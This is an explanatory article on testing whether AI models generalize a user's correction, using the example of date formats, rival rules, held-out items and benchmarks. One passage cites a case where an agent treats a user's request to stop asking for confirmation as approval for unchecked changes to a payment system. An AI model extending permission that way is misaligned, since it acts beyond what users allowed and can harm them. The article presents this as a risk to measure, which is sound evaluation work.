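# Measuring whether a model learned a user's rule or only memorized the corrected example

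## What a model can take from a correction

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Each piece depends on the preceding text and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents such as Claude Code run on these models, and their users spend a lot of time correcting them because the tone is wrong, a summary is too long, or a file belongs in another folder. The model usually fixes the output at once, but that is poor evidence that it will do better on the next task.

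A *correction* here is feedback in which a user tells the model that a particular output was wrong and what it should have been, often without giving a reason. For example, a user is editing a report for a client, and the model's draft gives the date of a meeting as 03/14/2026. The user replies, "write 14 March 2026, not 03/14/2026," and the model changes the date. The *corrected example* is the passage the user corrected, together with the output the user asked for.

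The user almost certainly meant more than one date. Suppose they wanted every date in text that clients will read to have the day as a plain number, then the month spelled out, then the year in four digits. That general instruction is the *intended rule*. The situations in which it should apply, here any text meant for a client, are its *scope*. The user's six-word message states neither and mentions no other document, so the model has to infer both.

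### Five outcomes

The simplest outcome is *no change*, where the next report still has its dates in the old format. This can happen even when the software has kept a record of the correction. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 29 checks based on one user's past corrections. Agents that could look up those corrections in a memory store still failed 57.5% of the checks, compared with 68.4% for agents with no record. One user's habits are a small sample for estimating a general failure rate.

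*Memorization* means that the model reproduces the fix on the corrected example, or on close copies of it, without applying the rule to new cases. For example, it now writes the March meeting's date correctly every time, but it still writes a July deadline in the next report as 07/02/2026.

If the model has learned the *intended rule*, it writes the July deadline as 2 July 2026 and uses the same format for every other date that a client will read. Correct use of the rule on in-scope cases that the user never corrected is *transfer*, which is what the user hoped for.

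The model may instead have learned a *rival rule*, which fits the corrected example but gives different answers elsewhere. One such rule is "Always write the day with two digits, then the month and the year." It formats the March date as the user asked, because 14 already has two digits, but it turns the July date into 02 July 2026. A broader rival, "Follow British conventions," produces the right dates but also wrongly changes "color" to "colour" throughout a report for a client in Ohio.

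Finally, the model may apply the rule outside its scope, which is called *overgeneralization*. For example, the user exports a table for an accounting program that accepts only dates with slashes, month first, and the model writes 2 July 2026 in the date column. Overgeneralization overlaps with learning a rival rule, since a rule with too wide a scope is in a sense a different rule. In practice, we can separate getting the format wrong from putting the right format in the wrong place, because different test cases reveal the two faults.

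| Outcome | Same report, meeting on 14 March | New client report, deadline on 2 July | Export for the accounting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 03/14/2026 | 07/02/2026 | 07/02/2026 |
| Memorization | 14 March 2026 | 07/02/2026 | 07/02/2026 |
| Intended rule | 14 March 2026 | 2 July 2026 | 07/02/2026 |
| Rival rule (two-digit day) | 14 March 2026 | 02 July 2026 | 07/02/2026 |
| Overgeneralization | 14 March 2026 | 2 July 2026 | 2 July 2026 |

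### Why a correct second attempt settles so little

If the user asks for the same report again and the date is right, that rules out only the "no change" outcome, as the first column of the table shows. The other four outcomes all produce the same date. Running the report ten more times won't distinguish them, and neither will rewording a sentence or two around the date, because a model that has memorized the fix can also handle close copies.

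In machine learning, *training data* is the material a model learns from, and *held-out data* is material the evaluator keeps out of training and uses to test the model. Google's *Overfitting*, a page from its introductory machine learning course, shows why both are needed with a map of healthy and sick trees in a forest. An elaborate boundary drawn around the known trees sorts nearly all of them correctly but misclassifies many trees in a new batch. The boundary has overfitted, which means it matches the training data so closely that it performs poorly on new data.

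A single correction gives the model one training example. Asking for the same report again tests the model on that example, and nearly any rule would score 100% on it. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) gives the similar example of a wet floor, which a leaking pipe explains as well as a spilled drink. Evidence that the model learned the user's rule therefore has to come from a *held-out item*, a test case the model did not see while the user was correcting it.

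Not every held-out item can distinguish the intended rule from the alternatives. The July deadline works because its day has a single digit. If the next report had contained 21 November instead, the two-digit rule would also have produced the right answer. New client reports, however many or varied, cannot distinguish the intended rule from an overgeneralized one, so testing for that requires a different kind of document, such as the accounting export.

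### Where the correction goes

A correction can stay in the conversation, go into a note that the software saves for later sessions, or change the model's weights, and the outcome may differ among the three. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, draws similar distinctions. It separates memory that serves one task from memory that lasts across tasks, and stored text that people can inspect and edit from information held in the model's parameters, or weights.

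The conversation doesn't change the model's weights. It adds the user's message about the date to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and the model conditions on that message like any other text. When material in the prompt changes a model's behavior without changing its weights, this is called *in-context learning*. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an open-book exam.

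Memorization here means that the model copies "14 March 2026" whenever the March meeting comes up but doesn't apply the correction to other dates in the same conversation. The word is slightly odd for this setting, because the date is only a few lines up and the model doesn't need to remember it.

The conversation is also the least durable of the three places. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*, each session starts with a fresh context window, which contains only what the software loads into it. An instruction the user gave only in conversation can disappear even sooner, when the software condenses a long session to save space. A model that applies a correction to every new case in one session might therefore not apply it at all in the next.

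Saved notes are the usual remedy. Claude Code lets the model write notes for itself from the user's corrections and loads the start of its notes file into every later session. ChatGPT has had a similar feature since April 2024, which at first relied on strong cues such as a request to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now also goes through past chats and builds a picture of the user. In both products the saved text reaches the model through its prompt, so acting on a note is also in-context learning. But the model now works from a rewritten version of the user's words, and the rewriting can lose or add details.

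Consider some notes a model could write after the date correction:

- "The meeting in the client report was on 14 March 2026."
- "User cares about dates."
- "In client reports, write dates like 14 March 2026."
- "Always write dates like 14 March 2026."

The note about the meeting is a written form of memorization because it records the fix but not the rule. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) calls this fault over-specialization, meaning that the memory depends on particular entities or procedures and so transfers poorly. The paper also has categories for notes that are too vague to act on, which fits "User cares about dates," and for notes that generalize too broadly, which fits the one that begins with "Always."

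A good note doesn't guarantee a good outcome, however. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways an agent can overgeneralize. It can record a wider instruction than the user gave, or it can later apply a note beyond its correct limits. The reverse also seems possible, since a capable model could read the narrow note about the March meeting and work out the format the user likes. Reading the notes therefore shows what the software stored, but only the model's later output shows which of the five outcomes has occurred. Anthropic describes its notes as context that the model tries to follow, with no guarantee that it will.

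The third place is the weights. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on new examples, adjusting its weights so that it behaves differently with nothing extra in its prompt. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, this is the closed-book exam. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one of several ways to train on corrections, starting from follow-up messages such as "I said YES or NO only." The method compares how probable each piece of the model's original answer is with and without the complaint in the prompt, and uses the difference as the training signal. In the report example, "03/14/2026" should become less probable once the user's objection is in the prompt, and training would adjust the weights to make it less probable even when the objection is absent.

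This kind of training also happens in commercial products. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says it collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from user interactions, converts them into reward signals and produces an updated model every five hours. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. One remark about a date presumably has very little effect among that much data. But many people share the same weights, so whatever the model learns in training also reaches users who never asked for it.

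The most familiar kind of memorization happens in a model's weights. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) sets out a prominent definition, in which a model memorizes when it outputs training data word for word and generalizes when it uses the underlying patterns to produce something new. A model that had memorized the date fix this way would complete the old report correctly with no reminder in its prompt, but still format the July deadline the old way. Nobody can tell which of the two has happened by reading the weights, as they could by reading a note.

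A model may generalize differently from a correction in its prompt than from the same correction learned through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information both ways, and overall the models used it more flexibly from the prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" can fail to say who A's son is, although models readily answer such questions when the statement is in the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues, working with artificial languages, found that models generalized about equally well from both methods to material unlike the training examples, so the size of the gap evidently depends on the task. Results for corrections in the prompt are therefore weak evidence about the same corrections after training, and evaluators have to specify which they measured.

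### What the difference costs the user

If the model doesn't change, or only memorizes the corrected example, the user has to repeat the correction. Anthropic advises users to write an instruction into a permanent file when they find themselves retyping a correction from the last session, and one of OpenAI's aims for memory is that users can tell ChatGPT something once and have it carry over. Applying a preference to situations the user never mentioned is harder. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports that models did worse on preferences they had to infer from a stated one than on the stated preference itself.

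Repeated mistakes are annoying, but the user can see them, because the wrong date is in the report they are checking. When a model applies a rule too broadly, the errors appear where the user isn't looking. The accounting program rejects the export, or the model changes a date inside a passage quoted from a contract. Liang and colleagues give an example with more at stake, in which a user who tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation during a routine clean-up has not approved unchecked changes to a payment system.

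Rival rules can be even worse, because their output may look just like what the user wanted. For example, a model might conclude from the correction that this user puts the day first. If it then found 07/02/2026 in the user's notes, meaning 2 July, it would write "7 February 2026" in the next client report. The format would be right, but the deadline would be almost five months too early. The March date could not have exposed this mistake, because 14 can only be the day.

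## Writing down the rule, its rivals and its limits

Before testing, the evaluator should write down the intended rule, its scope, its exceptions and at least three rival rules, and then choose test items on which those rules give different answers. A six-word correction leaves much of the rule unstated, so an evaluator who sees the model's output first can easily decide that the user meant something close to what the model did.

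In the date example, the intended rule is to write dates in the form 14 March 2026 in any text that a client will read. An exception is a case inside that scope where the rule doesn't apply. For example, if a report quotes a contract, the dates in the quotation should stay as they are in the contract.

The four rivals below differ from the intended rule in where they apply. The narrowest covers only the string 03/14/2026. Another covers this client's reports, a third covers all prose, including memos to colleagues, and the broadest covers everything, including code and file names. Each item's source material has the date with slashes, and the table shows whether a model following each rule would change it.

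| Test item | This string only | This client's reports | Intended rule: all client text | All prose | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected report, 14 March | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| New report for the same client, 2 July | Keeps | Changes | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Email to another client, 2 July | Keeps | Keeps | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Memo to a colleague, 2 July | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Changes | Changes |
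| Script that filters records by date, 2 July | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Changes |
| Contract quoted in a report for the same client, 2 July | Keeps | Changes | Keeps | Changes | Changes |

The corrected report can't separate any of the rules, but each of the next four rows separates two neighboring ones. Four items can therefore tell five rules apart, provided the model follows one of them consistently. The last row checks the exception. The memo is a *near-scope item*, a test case that resembles the corrected example but falls outside the rule. All the new items use 2 July, so they can also show whether the model follows the two-digit rival.

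### Why one example never settles the rule

Four rivals is a practical number, but no list could be complete. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue." An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two rules disagree about any emerald first observed after the date.

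A grue-like version of the date rule would be "Write dates like 14 March 2026 until the end of the month, then go back to slashes." It fits the user's correction, and no further correction this month could rule it out. Nobody would mean it, but we know that from our knowledge of people and dates, not from the example.

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) describes a learner who hears a blue triangle called a "blick." The learner will decide that the word means "triangle" if they pay attention to shape, or "blue object" if they pay attention to color. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to choose one rule over another that fits equally well. When a model has seen only one correction, this bias largely determines which rule it learns, so a sensible list of rivals leaves out the grue-like rules and includes those a user might have meant and those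 models tend to learn.

### The size principle

Among the rules that fit an example, some are more likely to be right than others. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* gives one reason, the *size principle*. If examples are picked at random from the |h| cases a rule covers, the probability of getting any particular n examples is (1/|h|)ⁿ, or zero if any of them falls outside the rule. A narrower rule therefore gives each case it covers a higher probability.

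Now suppose a narrow rule covers 10 contexts, a broad one covers those 10 and 90 others, and the two start out equally likely. The examples all fall in the narrow rule's contexts. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the narrow rule is:

- after one example, (1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/100) = 10/11, or about 91%
- after two examples, (1/100) ÷ (1/100 + 1/10,000) = 100/101, or about 99%

If the broad rule were right, both examples would have fallen by chance in the same tenth of the cases it covers. Starting odds matter too. A learner who initially thought the broad rule ten times as likely as the narrow one would consider them equally likely after one example.

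All this holds only if the examples are drawn from the cases the rule covers, as they might be if a teacher chose them. Users mostly correct whatever error turns up in the document they have open. A user who spends the week on client reports will make all of that week's corrections in client reports, whether the rule they have in mind covers client text or all prose. Both rules then give the corrections the same probability, so the odds between them stay equal whether there is one correction or twenty.

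The text a user leaves uncorrected can be more informative. Suppose the user also reads a memo that has dates with slashes and doesn't object. If their rule covered all prose, they must have missed an error. Assuming they catch four errors in five, the probability that they wouldn't object is 1/5 under the broad rule and 1 under the narrow one, which shifts the odds to 5 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule. An evaluator who takes corrections from real conversations should therefore keep the surrounding outputs that the user saw and accepted.

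People seem to narrow their guesses roughly as the size principle predicts. Tenenbaum showed eight people numbers that fit a hidden rule and asked how likely other numbers were to fit it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although "even numbers" also fits those examples. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only 7 powers of two (counting 1), so with equal starting odds the narrower rule is favored by about 7 to 1 after one example and 2,600 to 1 after four. However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle more often when the task made it explicit that the examples came from the category itself, but even then not reliably.

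Language models may not narrow their guesses unless something prompts them to. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave the number game to five models, including GPT-4o, and found no strong sign of the size principle when they asked the question alone. When the prompt also listed properties of each number, such as "even" or "a power of 2," the effect began to appear, and GPT-4o came close to matching people. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to keep the table of rivals out of the test prompt, since listing the candidate rules can change which one a model picks.

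The calculation is also limited because it starts from a list of two rules. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, point out that researchers usually build such lists by hand, and that Bayesian accounts typically don't explain where the candidates come from. The 10/11 is a share between the two rules the evaluator thought of, so a rule the evaluator missed gets no share, however likely the model is to follow it.

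### Ambiguous lessons, unambiguous tests

Several research groups have trained models on examples that fit two rules and then tested them on items where the rules disagree. McCoy and colleagues did this with small neural networks that learned to turn statements into questions. In every training example, the networks could form the right question by moving either the main verb's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "don't") or the first auxiliary to the front. The networks were then tested on sentences like "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle," where moving the main verb's auxiliary gives a question that starts with "Do" and moving the first auxiliary gives one that starts with "Don't."

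One type of network got essentially every sentence right on an ordinary test, which used the same kinds of sentences as the training, but followed the main-verb rule on only 1% of the disambiguating items. Another type scored 77% on the ordinary test and followed the main-verb rule on 78% of the disambiguating items. These figures are medians over 100 training runs. Anyone choosing between the two types by their ordinary test scores would have picked the wrong one. Chance also had a large effect. Copies of a third type, identical except for their random starting point and the order of their training examples, followed the main-verb rule at rates from 17% to 90%.

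The networks could learn either rule, despite their preferences. When McCoy and colleagues added training sentences that fit only one of the two rules, both types of network they tried learned whichever rule the sentences supported and chose the right first word every time.

McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each sentence, where the rules differ, because most networks made mistakes elsewhere. They also excluded sentences in which both auxiliaries were the same word. Both choices carry over to user corrections. In the date example, this means scoring only the date and dropping any item on which two rules produce the same string.

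Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave the same tasks to large language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with up to eight examples in the prompt. Most of the models did well on ordinary items, but their scores on the disambiguating ones varied widely. Most errors on the question task came from an unanticipated third rule, which was to move whichever auxiliary was not negative.

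That rule is easy to miss. In "The unicorn that hasn't entertained the newts has observed the yak," it picks "has," which is correct. If the sentence has "has" first and "hasn't" second, it still picks "has," which is now the answer the "first auxiliary" rule gives. If only the two listed rules were scored, a model that always followed this one would appear to switch between them.

The only way to catch a rule missing from the table is to read the wrong answers. If a model changes the date in the memo but not in the email to another client, it isn't following any rule in the table. Perhaps it changes dates only in documents with headings. The evaluator should add that rule to the table and test it on new items, because almost any set of mistakes will fit some rule made up afterward.

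Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, provide a convenient way to score such tests. They showed two versions of GPT-3 sixteen labeled examples at a time. In one setup, every review with the label 1 was a positive review of a movie and every review with the label 0 was a negative review of a restaurant, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The disambiguating items included positive restaurant reviews. For each rule h, they reported the *h-accuracy*, which is the share of disambiguating items on which the model's answer matches that rule:

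h-accuracy = (number of items where the model's answer equals h's answer) ÷ (number of items)

With two rules and two possible labels, the two shares always add up to 100%. Dates are more useful here because a model can write them in many ways. On items where the listed rules all disagree, the shares can add up to less than 100%, and the remainder consists of answers that follow unlisted rules or are plain mistakes.

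Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to the alternatives. Si and colleagues then tried to steer them toward less obvious rules, such as one based on the length of the text. The version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions matched the less obvious rule on 30.5% of items, averaged over all the tasks. Replacing half of the examples with ones that fit only that rule raised the figure to 51.6%. Stating the rule as an instruction raised it to 54.7%, and adding a short explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%. No method worked consistently against a strong bias. This was a 2022 model, and current ones follow instructions far better. Still, the comparison suggests keeping corrections that come with a reason separate from those without one, since a reason may convey the rule better than an improved example.

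The choice of examples still matters with more recent models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that fit several rules with examples that pointed to one, with the same number of examples and the same test questions. Both models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, were more accurate after seeing examples that pointed to one rule, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. Making the date correction in one email to somebody else is probably more useful than repeating it in five more reports for the same client.

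### Simple rules and sufficient examples

Another way to choose among rules that fit is to take the simplest. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models do this with the INABHYD benchmark. Each problem describes a small world of invented categories with some facts missing, along with observations that the missing facts would explain. An answer is *weakly* correct if it explains all the observations, and *strongly* correct if it matches the missing facts exactly, which are also the simplest explanation. For example, if rats and squirrels are both rodents, "all rodents are mammals" can replace the separate statements "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals".

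GPT-5.4 and o3, the strongest models in the study, were often nearly perfect by the weak standard in the simplest worlds. Their accuracy by the strong standard was lower and fell faster as the worlds grew. Some of the models' answers just repeated an observation as its own explanation, much like a saved note that only records the corrected example. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the two standards remain useful because a rule that only reproduces the corrected example meets the weak standard but not the strong one.

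For user corrections, though, the simplest rule isn't necessarily the right one. In the date example, "always write dates like this" is wrong, even though it is simpler than a rule with a scope and an exception. The size principle favors the narrowest rule and simplicity favors the broadest, but the user's rule is somewhere in between. A model that picks either extreme may be reasoning sensibly from the information it has, so a test based on one ambiguous correction mostly measures the model's bias toward narrow or broad rules.

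To measure whether a model *can* learn a rule, the examples have to be sufficient to identify it. Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, get this guarantee from mathematics. Their tasks are rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "change a to b when it comes right after b." In one of their classes of rules, what happens to a letter depends only on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it. The inputs of length k or less, together with their outputs, are then enough to determine the whole rule. With k = 2 and the letters a and b, that takes six pairs:

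| Input | a | b | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a | b | aa | ab | bb | bb |

Only the pair in which ba becomes bb shows a change, and on its own it also fits the rule "change every a to b." The pairs in which nothing changes eliminate that rule. The guarantee also depends on knowing the class of rules and the value of k, which Hua and colleagues include in the prompt.

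The best model tested was o3-mini, from early 2025. On a hard setting with k = 4, four letters and three rewriting rules to find, it recovered 73% of the rules in this class, but only one in ten of its full answers reproduced all the examples it had seen. Models also tended to do worse when given examples beyond the sufficient set. Apart from rules that were missing or entirely wrong, the errors were more often too general than too specific. The scores are now dated, but the method is still useful because ambiguous examples can't explain a wrong answer on such a task.

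An evaluator can copy the method by treating the five rules in the date table as the only candidates. The original correction fits all five. A second correction, in an email to another client, rules out the two narrowest. More corrections like these could never rule out "all prose" or "everything," because both cover every case that the intended rule covers. The user can rule those two out only by objecting to a change, for instance by telling the model to put the slashes back in a memo. Those three pieces of feedback leave only the intended rule. Testing the model on new items after the first correction shows which rule it applies by default, and testing it on another new set after all three pieces of feedback shows whether it can learn the rule the user wants.

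### When the user's scope is unclear

Sometimes the evaluator can't fill in the table. The user who corrected the client report may never have thought about memos, and two reasonable people could disagree about what that user would want.

The best solution is to ask the user about concrete cases before running the model. "Would you want this date changed in a memo to a colleague?" is much easier to answer than "What is the scope of your rule?" If the user answers "I don't mind," either format is acceptable and the item can't count for or against the model.

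When the evaluator works from old conversation logs, the user often can't be asked what they meant. Two people can then fill in the table separately, without seeing any model output, and the evaluator can drop the items on which they disagree. This can remove items near the edge of the rule's scope, which are the most likely to reveal overgeneralization. If half the memo items are dropped, the results can still show whether the rule transfers to other client documents, but they provide only weak evidence about where the model stops applying it. The evaluator should report how many items of each kind were dropped.

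The third option is to keep the unclear items and give credit for a clarifying question, since a good assistant might ask, "Should I use this format in internal memos too?" The credit should apply only to items that the evaluator marked as unclear in advance, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by asking about every date. The answer to the question should also help determine which of the remaining possible rules the user meant. "Would you like me to change the date?" earns no credit because the answer applies to only one memo. "Is this for all your documents, or just the ones clients see?" does earn credit, and the evaluator can answer it and check whether the model then gets the next memo right.

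## Building held-out tasks at increasing distance from the correction

With the rules and exceptions written down, the evaluator can start testing. The procedure is short, but skipping any part of it can make a model look as though it learned more than it did:

1. Give the model the correction and let it fix the output.
2. Freeze the state.
3. Open a fresh session for each test item.
4. Make an ordinary request, with no further feedback or hints, and score the first answer.

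The *frozen state* is the prompt, notes or weights as they stand after the correction, kept unchanged during testing. The evaluator freezes saved notes by copying them and blocking edits, and freezes trained weights by keeping one saved version. A correction that exists only in the conversation would disappear in a fresh session, so the evaluator saves the conversation up to the corrected reply and starts every item from a new copy. If the items shared one conversation, a correct date in the first answer would become an extra example for the second.

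*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure to test whether personal agents, which keep notes and files about one user, improve with experience. The agent's context is cleared between tasks, so anything it carries over has to come from saved material. Later requests don't restate the rule or repeat the wording that went with it. Saving can also fail without anyone noticing. One agent, Hermes, often recorded a correction in one session, then read an older file in the next and gave the outdated answer. Before freezing the notes, the evaluator should therefore check that the correction reached them, especially in products that write notes in the background.

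The corrected report should not be in a folder that the model can open during the test, because the model could copy the date format from it. The request should not hint at the rule either, because "Write the July report, and remember how I like dates" tests whether the model responds to a reminder. If the evaluator points out a wrong date and scores the second attempt, the result reflects two corrections.

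### Five steps away from the corrected example

The test items should range in steps from the corrected example to tasks that share little with it except the rule.

| Step | Test item | Correct date | What else could explain a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item | The original request for the client report | 14 March 2026 | Memorization of that date |
| Paraphrase | The same report, requested in other words and with the meeting in a different paragraph | 14 March 2026 | Memorization that survives rewording |
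| New instance | A new report for the same client, with a deadline of 07/02/2026 | 2 July 2026 | A rule for this client's reports only |
| New document type | An email to another client about a visit on 08/05/2026 | 5 August 2026 | A habit of converting any date with slashes |
| New task | A project plan for a client, with a stage that ends four weeks after the June 9 kickoff | 7 July 2026 | A rule for all prose, including internal memos |

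Retesting the model on the same item only shows whether the correction took effect. If the model fails, the problem is probably in how the software stored or retrieved the correction, and failures on later steps are then little evidence about generalization. The new instance is the first step that could show transfer.

The email differs from the corrected report in both document type and client. If the model gets the email wrong, the evaluator can't tell which difference caused the error, so it helps to add an email to the original client and a report for the new one.

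The project plan is the furthest from the correction because it contains no date with slashes to convert. The model has to work out the date and recognize that a client will read the plan. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the rule. An answer of 8 July 2026 has an arithmetic mistake but the right format, so it should count as a correct use of the rule.

A model that passes every step could still be following the rival "all prose" rule, and only near-scope items such as the memo can rule that out. Each step also needs several items with different dates and requests, because otherwise a single mistake could look like the limit of what the model learned.

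### Near and far examples in MIRAGE

A model that has learned a rule should do about equally well on every case the rule covers. *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with made-up rules for changing short lists of digits. The rules add entries together, copy them, swap them, replace them with a constant, or multiply them and add a constant. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7].

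Li and colleagues show the model several inputs with their outputs, which they call facts, and then give it one of two tasks. In *rule induction* it has to state the rule, and in *example inference* it has to give the output for a new input. Models were usually better at example inference. With five facts about lists of three digits, GPT-4o answered 68% of the new cases correctly but stated the right rule only 41% of the time. For Claude 3.5 on lists of five digits, the figures were 65% and 22%. A few results went the other way, such as GPT-4 on lists of eight digits, which did slightly better at stating the rule.

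Li and colleagues tested whether the answers were just easier to guess by changing one fact so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks, which makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation, but putting a rule into words may still be a separate difficulty.

Li and colleagues then varied how closely the facts resembled the test case. They measured the distance between a fact's input x and the test input t as the largest difference between matching digits:

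d(x, t) = max |xₖ − tₖ|, over all positions k

The inputs [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7] are at a distance of 1. In the main comparison, a near fact was within a distance of 1 of the test input, and a far fact differed from it by more than 1 in every position. The same rules also appeared in other forms, such as word problems about trading items. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with five facts and five entries in each list.

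| Form of the problem | Near facts | Random facts | Far facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of digits | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Word problems | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Python code | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Strings of letters | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Adding facts didn't close the gap. With eight facts about lists, accuracy was 0.86 with near facts and 0.61 with far ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that models answer by adapting a similar example, which they call neighbor-based reasoning. But a wrong rule could produce the same pattern. If C is 7 in every fact the model sees, the model might learn [B + 7, B + 7, C]. It would then be right about [3, 4, 7] and wrong about [5, 2, 1]. An evaluator who used only near items couldn't detect either problem.

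Models also did best when the facts and the test case had the same form, and they transferred between lists and code more easily than between either of those and word problems. The same happened after fine-tuning. A version of Llama 3 8B trained on 8,000 list problems scored 82% on new list problems and 80% on code, but only 24% on word problems. So a new document type may be further from the correction than it looks, even when the rule is identical.

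The last measure in *MIRAGE* is *deductive density*, which shows how far a correct answer extends. It uses only the tasks in which the model got the original test case right. For each of these tasks, Li and colleagues tried five more cases within a chosen distance of the original and calculated the share a that the model got right. Deductive density is the average of those shares:

deductive density = (sum of a over these tasks) ÷ (number of these tasks)

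In one setting with GPT-4o, it was above 0.9 for cases within 1 of the original. In another, it was only about 0.5 over the whole range of inputs. It rose when the facts were more spread out, which is another reason to take corrections from varied documents.

The same calculation works for corrections. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 corrections, and the model gets the corrected item right when retested for 16 of them. The model's average score on new document types for those 16 shows how well corrections generalize once they have taken effect. The evaluator should report the other four separately, because the problem there may be more with storing the correction than with generalizing it.

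### Results with newer models

The models in *MIRAGE* date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated its near-and-far comparison on current ones. Later studies cover parts of the question, with mixed results.

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) re-examined the gap between answers and stated rules by giving models 100 or 200 examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. The models still often predicted new cases accurately while stating the wrong rule, typically one that included irrelevant features. This makes ambiguous examples a less likely explanation for the gap, but all four models tested were from 2024 or early 2025.

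*MatheMagic* (2025) altered the rules of arithmetic and found that most models did better when given the rule with no examples than when given 512 examples with no rule. When models failed with the examples, they had worked out the wrong rule rather than ignored the examples. A user who makes one correction provides far fewer than 512 examples.

Studies disagree about whether reasoning at length helps models find hidden rules. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models did worse than others. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which tested 12 models on a game about categories of words, found reasoning models generally stronger, although no model came close to the best possible performance. When models lost, they were more likely to have proposed rules about the surface of the words than about their meaning. *Multimodal In-Context Learning with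 Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) reports that models that stated more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. This compares models with one another, so each model could still be better at answering than at stating the rule.

The most relevant recent study, *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), added simulated corrections to the learning tasks in *PAST-Bench*. It then tested agents that had learned from these corrections on 34 tasks in similar contexts and 26 with larger changes in topic, names or wording. The table shows the scores with and without a full record of the earlier interactions in the prompt.

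| Model | Near, no record | Near, with record | Far, no record | Far, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.648 | 0.950 | 0.634 | 0.910 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.640 | 0.962 | 0.551 | 0.951 |

The record helped GPT-6 Luna slightly less on the far tasks and DeepSeek slightly more, so both models evidently applied what they had learned to distant tasks. However, the learning tasks in *PAST-Bench* often state a rule or fact outright, so an agent has less to infer than it would from a single corrected date.

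Distance mattered more for longer procedures. Liu, Wang and colleagues also used tasks from *SkillEvolBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Lei, Wan and colleagues. The record raised the two models' scores by 0.083 and 0.111 when the scenario changed, but by only 0.027 and 0.004 when a task combined several procedures.

### Returning to the same task

Some studies of learning from mistakes retest an agent on a task it has already failed. This shows whether a fix lasts, which matters to a user who does the same work every week, but it covers only the shortest distance from the correction.

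In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent that failed a task wrote up to 24 short examples of what to do instead, then trained an adapter, a small add-on to its weights, on them. The researchers gave the agent each of 185 previously failed tasks three more times. It solved 52 the first time and 35 of those (67.3%) both later times, compared with 42.9% for an agent that retried without a saved lesson.

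At each encounter, however, the agent first tried the task without the lesson and loaded the lesson only after failing. The test therefore depended on the agent getting feedback that it had failed. In the date example, the user would still see 03/14/2026 first, and the agent would apply its lesson only after the user complained again.

Kansal and colleagues also tried frozen lessons on new tasks. Lessons from easy research questions raised the agent's score on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%. Retrying without the lessons gave 43%, so part of the gain came from the second attempt, and the lessons accounted for about seven extra tasks. But the harder questions weren't built to require the same rules as the easy ones, so the result can't show which rule, if any, carried over.

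*SkillEvolBench* separates old tasks from new ones more clearly. For each of 30 procedures, an agent works through three learning tasks and writes *skills*, saved instructions it can load later. Lei and colleagues then freeze the skills and test the agent on the same three tasks and on three new ones. With the skills it wrote from experience, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 38.9% to 48.9% on the old tasks but fell from 37.8% to 32.2% on the new ones.

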